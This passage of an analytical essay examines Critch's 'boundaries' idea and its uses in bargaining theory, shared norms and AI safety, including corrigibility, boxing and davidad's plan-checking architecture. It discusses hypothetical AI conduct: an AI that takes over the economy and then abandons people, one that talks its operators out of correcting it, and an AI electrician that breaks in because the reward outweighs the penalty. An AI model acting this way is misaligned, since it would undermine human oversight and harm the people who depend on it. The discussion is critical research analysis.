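It is hard to find a boundary around a fully remote company as a whole. A commenter on Lakin's 2024 post pointed out that the only coherent membranes seem to be around the employees' bodies. Critch allows boundaries in abstract spaces, so the company's could consist of its passwords, its contracts and the channels through which it deals with customers. That seems workable, but employees can then cross the company's boundary in their private lives. When one of them tells a friend about a secret project, information leaves the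 company outside its official channels, even though it leaves the employee normally, as speech. Another commenter argued that friendships, families and parties also have shared membranes of varying strength, and that a theory must allow these to dissolve without anything having gone wrong.

### Gap junctions and changing preferences

Critch wanted to use another kind of merging as a guide to human life. Specialised junctions connect cells in all tissues (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002, *Molecular Biology of the Cell*). One kind, the gap junction, is a channel that lets ions and small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells. In Part 3b, Critch credits the biologist Michael Levin with showing how opening these channels lets cells cooperate and make decisions as groups, and how it affects the way cancer forms and is destroyed.

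Critch uses embryonic cells to think about when people should let social contact change their preferences. Bayes' theorem tells people how to update their beliefs on new evidence, but no comparable rule exists for preferences. In practice, Critch thinks, preferences "slosh around" between people and tend to become more like those of the people nearby. This looks terrible if you expect people to be individually rational, but it also makes it easier for them to get along. Embryonic cells influence each other in a similar way, and they manage to build a body. Critch hopes that the pattern in which these cells open and close their boundaries will help answer the question for people.

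The comparison works best as an explanation of how cooperation can arise between parties that each keep a membrane, and is much weaker as a guide to what people should do. The cells of a body nearly all descend from one fertilised egg and share its genes, and most of them will leave no descendants outside that body. Many cells die as a normal part of development, including those between the future fingers, and the embryo succeeds if the whole body works. People have separate lives and often want to keep their own views even when the group would run more smoothly if they gave them up. Someone who stops cooperating may be a dissident with a good point, so we can't judge them as we would a cell that may become a cancer.

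The paramecia are a better model for people who want to remain independent, since each opens up for a limited exchange and then separates. They are less useful as a model for living together for decades, which is the part of the problem that led Critch to embryos.

### The critics' dilemma

A commenter on Lakin's 2024 post suspected that no precise definition of a membrane could do what its supporters wanted. The commenter predicted that critics of any definition could easily find ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing the membrane, or else show that the definition was unworkable. Claiming an absurdly large membrane, such as an entire US state, would avoid the first problem, but other people would then have to pierce it constantly, and some notion of implied consent would have to determine which crossings were violations.

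The first half of the dilemma has plenty of examples besides food. One commenter imagined that Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he secretly creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer, which changes nothing inside Steve's membrane. In the discussion under the 2023 compilation, a critic described an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Lakin answered that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That answer wouldn't cover an AI that had never promised anything.

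In a comment, Miyazono asked which toxins, and how much of them, you could feed someone before it became a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in his own breath was acceptable. A ban on putting any harmful substance into another person's body would forbid sharing a room. Davidad avoids this by appealing to normal operating conditions. That makes the rule workable, but someone still has to decide what is normal.

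The dilemma remains a conjecture. Another commenter objected that its author hadn't shown that it holds for every possible membrane, but offered a more specific version. In that version, a rule that refers only to the state of the membrane will very probably either let adversaries damage the inside or constrain the being in ways it would hate. This commenter still thought boundaries were a necessary part of a larger theory.

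Lakin and davidad both treated boundaries as only part of the theory. Lakin wrote that the absence of piercing captures "a good chunk" of safety, and davidad agreed that other requirements, such as clean air and water, would be needed too. This is a fair answer to the case of the supermarkets, because a separate rule about food would deal with it. It is less convincing about manipulation. Lakin lists a mind that filters incoming information among the main examples of a membrane, and suggests that people whose mental boundaries stay intact aren't manipulated. But under davidad's definition, a sufficiently ordinary advert could manipulate people while leaving those boundaries intact.

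## What respect for boundaries is supposed to achieve

Critch hoped that respect for boundaries would help people bargain, give strangers something to agree on, and make AI systems safer. He developed the bargaining argument furthest, and it doesn't depend on the mathematics of Part 3a.

### Somewhere to walk away to

Game theorists often can't predict how a negotiation will end, because a huge range of outcomes can be stable if the parties can make commitments or expect to deal with each other repeatedly. Bargaining theorists try to pick out one of these outcomes. A well-known method, from the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Measuring a gain requires a starting point, and Nash used the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree.

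Suppose Dora and Emil can harvest 10 sacks of grain by working together, and every sack is worth as much to them as the last. Alone, Dora could grow 4 sacks behind her fence, while Emil has no land and would get nothing. If Dora's share is x, the Nash solution maximises

(x − 4)(10 − x)

which gives x = 7. Dora gets 7 sacks and Emil gets 3, so the deal makes each of them 3 sacks better off. Now take away the fence, so that Emil could trample Dora's crop until only 1 sack was left. The product becomes (x − 1)(10 − x), and the split moves to 5.5 and 4.5. If Emil could carry off the other 3 sacks instead of ruining them, his own fallback would rise to 3. He would then get 6 sacks and Dora 4, which is no more than she could have grown alone behind a fence. Emil doesn't have to raid anything for this to happen, because the possibility is enough to change what Dora will accept.

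Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argued that a fixed disagreement point assumes that the boundaries between the parties are already respected. What happens during a negotiation can change what the parties get outside it, a problem Nash wrote about in 1953, three years after proposing his bargaining solution. For example, if someone threatens you during a business meeting, you might have them arrested instead of just going home. A walk-away price is meaningful only if both sides have a safe place to go, which for many people is their home. Norms such as "mind your own business" therefore make bargaining simpler everywhere else.

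To find the disagreement point, Critch suggests looking for protection that already exists. A strong physical barrier is the clearest case. If there isn't one, a social convention might provide the protection. Failing that, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing which of them they would be. He labels these research ideas and doesn't turn them into a new bargaining solution.

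Bargaining theorists have an alternative, the "coco" solution, which doesn't assume a constant disagreement point. But it requires the parties to be able to transfer utility to each other, which Critch thought was a problem because different people's utilities are so hard to compare. Wentworth replied that money is good enough, provided the stakes are small enough that each extra dollar is worth about the same. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that the stakes aren't small in the games that matter most, such as superintelligent AIs deciding how to use the resources of the universe. Boundaries therefore seem most useful to bargaining theory in high-stakes conflicts like wars, but these are also the conflicts in which the parties are most likely to attack each other's boundaries.

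In the comments on *Acausal normalcy* (2023), a reader asked Critch why civilisations wouldn't simply merge their utility functions. He replied that they would first need to decide whether, how and how much to merge, and that one of them might have exaggerated its preferences to exploit the procedure. In the grain example, if Emil claims that each sack is worth twice as much to him as to Dora, maximising the sum of utilities gives him all 10, and Dora gets less than she could grow alone. His exaggeration doesn't change which split maximises the Nash product, because doubling Emil's gain doubles the product for every possible split. Critch credits Garrabrant with the observation that adding utilities is more like having no boundary and multiplying them is more like having one.

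The parties can also bargain over the fallback itself. In a comment on Part 1, Vladimir Nesov described a series of escalations in which each failed negotiation leaves the parties with tighter, less comfortable boundaries, and they bargain again from there. If Dora and Emil can't agree on the harvest, they may next have to agree on whether he stays out of her field. The fence gives them a fixed disagreement point only as long as neither of them tries to renegotiate the fence.

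### Fences in the wrong place

How Dora got her land doesn't affect the calculation. If her grandfather drove Emil's family off it, she still gets 7 sacks, and everyone who respects the fence helps her keep the proceeds of an earlier violation. The veil of ignorance might not justify the fence either, since people who didn't know whether they would be Dora or Emil might prefer to divide the land.

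Many boundaries are also partly a matter of choice. In a comment on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad, Miyazono pointed out that property rights and the sovereignty of communities depend on culture, local law and custom, and so vary wildly. He saw an advantage in accepting this, since developers could build AI systems to match whatever boundaries the law already protects. But those systems would also protect the law's injustices. This counts against treating respect for existing boundaries as a complete moral ideal. It doesn't refute Critch's account of bargaining, which depends on boundaries being stable, whether or not they are fair.

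Some people won't accept any fallback that leaves others alone. A zealot who thinks the neighbours' private worship endangers everyone won't be satisfied if both sides go home. An abolitionist would rightly have refused to leave slaveholders in peace on their plantations. A critic commenting on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* gave the example of killing Hitler in 1940, which many people would consider ethical. Lakin wondered whether the theory would need a rule like "minimize net boundary violations", but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. Such a rule would also need a way to weigh violations against each other, which Critch's formulas don't supply.

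### Something to agree on

Critch conjectures that boundaries can serve as Schelling points for norms. A Schelling point, named after Thomas Schelling, is a choice people make without communicating because each expects the others to make it too. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris tomorrow but can't communicate will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. If boundaries are easier to observe than preferences, as Critch argues in Part 3b, strangers should find it easier to settle on "don't enter my home without asking" than on a rule about what anyone should want.

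In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch extended this to civilisations too far apart ever to communicate, and suggested that respect for boundaries is "probably pretty normal" among them too. He said openly that he was speculating, and left a strong argument for the conclusion until later. A later reviewer found the idea somewhat plausible but wrote that Critch had so far given little compelling mathematics for it. The reviewer added that most civilisations might, for some unknown reason, hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them.

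*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, from May 2023, tries to supply the missing argument. The post describes poker players who cheat by pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount, to see how the others react. If a table tolerates this, honest players leave for one that doesn't, so tables with good norms outcompete the others, much as cooperative groups can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the argument would support any rule that keeps cheats away, whether or not it concerns a boundary. It also assumes that honest players have another table to go to. The post gives no payoffs or proof.

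Its other example, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is more helpful. You are selling a used computer and hope for $500 to $800, while the buyer is willing to pay $400 to $600. Normally you might settle on $550, but a buyer who can see from your face that you are pleased will push for less. Privacy therefore protects your bargaining position, somewhat as a fence protects property, even when nobody can touch what you own.

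Critch made his most careful case in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026). He imagines members of every kind of successful civilisation trying to give the same answer to a moral question without communicating, such as whether stealing is good or bad, all else being equal. He defines stealing as violating the boundaries around someone's resources without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. A short argument for calling it bad is that any complex group needs some stable expectations about resources, while arguments for calling it good are contrived. Everyone can notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer to converge on. Critch claims that they would recognise this answer, but he doesn't assume that they would all refrain from stealing.

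Critch calls the general principle "theorem-like" and admits that a more complicated argument might overturn a particular answer. Even if the principle holds, the conjecture about boundaries remains unproved. He compares each norm with its opposite, but doesn't compare norms about boundaries with norms about preferences or welfare. Mutually beneficial trade, which he defines by its benefits to each side, passes the same test. His argument also works for any system of property, so it can't determine where the boundaries are. Dora and Emil, for example, could agree that stealing is bad and still accuse each other of it.

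The idea is hard to test on human groups because other explanations are usually available. In Part 2, Critch suggested that AI companies resist taking responsibility for the safety of the whole world partly because doing so would seem to violate a lot of boundaries. A commenter thought the companies' unwillingness to give up profit explained this well enough.

Another commenter doubted that boundaries would last once AI could replace people at every job. The commenter argued that people's boundaries hold because anyone who breaks through them faces damaging resistance, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would have little to fear from it. Critch thinks that almost any agent benefits from being a predictable partner, which partly answers this objection. But he strongly suspects that AI systems won't automatically discover and obey norms about boundaries, so their designers would have to make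 them respect boundaries.

### Opening an AI to correction

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. In Part 3b, Critch describes an incorrigible AI as one with a boundary around its processing that is too well defended for people to get through. A corrigible AI opens this boundary so people can make changes. It must also respect the boundary around people's thinking about whether to correct it. An AI that accepted every correction but talked its operators out of wanting to make any wouldn't be corrigible in Critch's sense.

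This description of corrigibility is clear, but it leaves open the hard question of whose corrections the AI should accept. An AI that opened its boundary to anyone would accept corrections from thieves. Critch says a solution would prescribe how and when the AI should open its boundary. Corrigibility is therefore another use for boundary protocols, which nobody has yet formalised.

Critch treats several other problems similarly. To confine an AI to a "box", he recommends defining the box by information flow rather than trusting the AI to stay inside because people prefer it. For an AI that overdoes its task, he suggests that "enough" will usually mean enough to sustain some living system, and that "too much" will often mean violating the boundaries of another system.

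In Critch's treatment of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twins are certain to make the same choice, so no Markov blanket makes one twin's choice independent of the other's. Critch concludes that each twin should regard both as a single organism for that decision. This may be good decision theory, but an observer would still see two people with separate skins. If the relevant boundary changes with the decision, it is less useful as something strangers can see and agree on.

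Critch proposes scoped consequentialism as a way to get useful work from an AI while limiting what it may do. A pure consequentialist chooses whatever action has the best results, while a scoped consequentialist has a goal but chooses effective actions only within a set scope. For example, an electrician is supposed to fix your wiring when you ask, but not to sneak into your living room and unplug the heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. You normally act as the boundary between the electrician and your home, but once you let the electrician in, the agreed repairs become the boundary between the electrician and the rest of your life. The scope can also limit what the electrician should think about.

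Critch warns against combining the goal and the scope into one score. Suppose an AI electrician loses 8 points for entering a house without permission and gains 10 for preventing a fault. It will break in, because a penalty allows a large enough gain to justify crossing the boundary. If breaking in is instead outside its scope, the AI doesn't consider it at all.

The scope is hard to specify. Critch objects to the electrician who sends emails through your thermostat partly because the emails don't contribute to the purpose of the job. To apply that test, an AI would have to know what you wanted from the repair, so the test still depends on preferences. Part 3b claims only that progress on natural boundaries would help "to the extent that scopes are natural boundaries", and the purpose of a repair isn't a natural boundary in the way a locked door is.

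### A short list of prohibitions

Davidad wanted to use boundaries in his Open Agency Architecture, a proposal in which people would keep a superintelligent AI in a box and take from it only plans for limited tasks over a limited time. Before using a plan, they would check it against a detailed model of the world to make sure it met certain safety criteria.

The plan depends partly on what Davidad called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means relating to duties). The hypothesis is that there is a set of measurements of possible futures that people can understand, that it is feasible to keep them all close to zero, and that humanity is very likely to survive if they stay there. One measurement might be how much extra infiltration a plan would cause for any person. Davidad liked boundaries because he hoped their definition would still work if an AI's way of representing the world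 was alien to us and kept changing. He also thought that protecting boundaries was far less ambitious than teaching an AI all human values.

The hypothesis is only about preventing catastrophe, so davidad could leave out cancer and cover clean air and water with separate rules. The harder problem is that safety and feasibility conflict. A rule against every unusual influence on people's bodies might stop an engineered pandemic, but without a workable account of consent it would also stop a new vaccine. Each exception makes the rules more practical but also gives an AI more room to do harm.

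An AI that takes over the economy and then abandons people is a serious problem for a list made up only of boundaries. People could choose to hand over the work at every step, and the AI wouldn't be doing anything to them when it stopped. The critic who proposed the example thought no finite list of prohibitions would guarantee humanity's survival. Davidad's limits on tasks and time are a partial answer, because an AI that only produces plans for limited tasks isn't running the economy. But a hundred successive plans for managing the power grid could each pass the check and still leave nobody who knew how to manage it. A prohibition on making people that dependent would help, although enforcing it would require measuring human competence as well as boundaries. The objection therefore shows that boundaries aren't enough, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, which allows other items on the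 list.

In the dialogue with davidad, Lakin also worried that if you had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, that person would no longer be sovereign from your point of view, and "the boundaries abstraction falls apart". Critch's definition can handle the scan, since reading the viscera directly is exfiltration. It applies less easily to an AI that predicts people just as well from what they freely say and do, because that information left through the active boundary. Davidad, who said he hadn't thought much about this, suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a world-model and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI understood them well enough to see them as background characters.

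### The workshops and after

Researchers met twice in 2024 to work on these questions. The first workshop explored what people might want to do with boundaries. The second, in April, was meant to settle the mathematical choices that would make the idea concrete enough to use. Few people attended both, and davidad couldn't come to the second. On its second day, a talk on control theory so impressed the participants that they spent much of the remaining time on related ideas. The workshop produced several write-ups, including one on generalising the law of requisite variety (roughly, that a system needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of disturbance it must counter).

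This is relevant to how a cell stays alive, but it doesn't define a boundary violation. Miyazono later distinguished boundaries that separate a body from its surroundings from "viability regimes", the ranges of conditions in which a system can function. A fever can take a person out of the viable range without breaking the skin. He also described a problem for future work. If scientists combine many models of the world, a violation specified in one should be recognisable in the others, so that a physiologist and a physicist, for example, could identify the same assault. Miyazono thought this problem was concrete enough to solve, but warned that work on it could move far from Critch's division into V, A, P and E.

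Davidad's plan had meanwhile become the basis of Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with funding that Lakin put at about £50 million over three years. The programme has since changed direction. According to ARIA (2025), it cancelled the selection for one of its technical areas and widened another into a toolkit for mathematical assurance, which includes verifying software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme will apply these tools to cybersecurity, and davidad has become a technical advisor. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification without knowing where a person's boundary lies, so the new aims don't require solving the problems the workshops focused on.

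Davidad's views have also changed. In January 2026, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad), he said that leading AI models already understood human values well enough that further improvement would probably make them better, although he considered the remaining risk of 5–8% unacceptable. An AI that understands what is good has less need for a list of prohibitions. He still expected independent minds to agree on the value of non-coercion, which is close to what Critch hopes for. But he called separate individuals an approximation, and said that all the value and meaning comes from the overlap between systems. He also doubted that such minds would all accept "one human, one vote", because it is difficult to identify individuals in general. Two years earlier, he had hoped that boundaries could be used to identify individuals, among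 other things.
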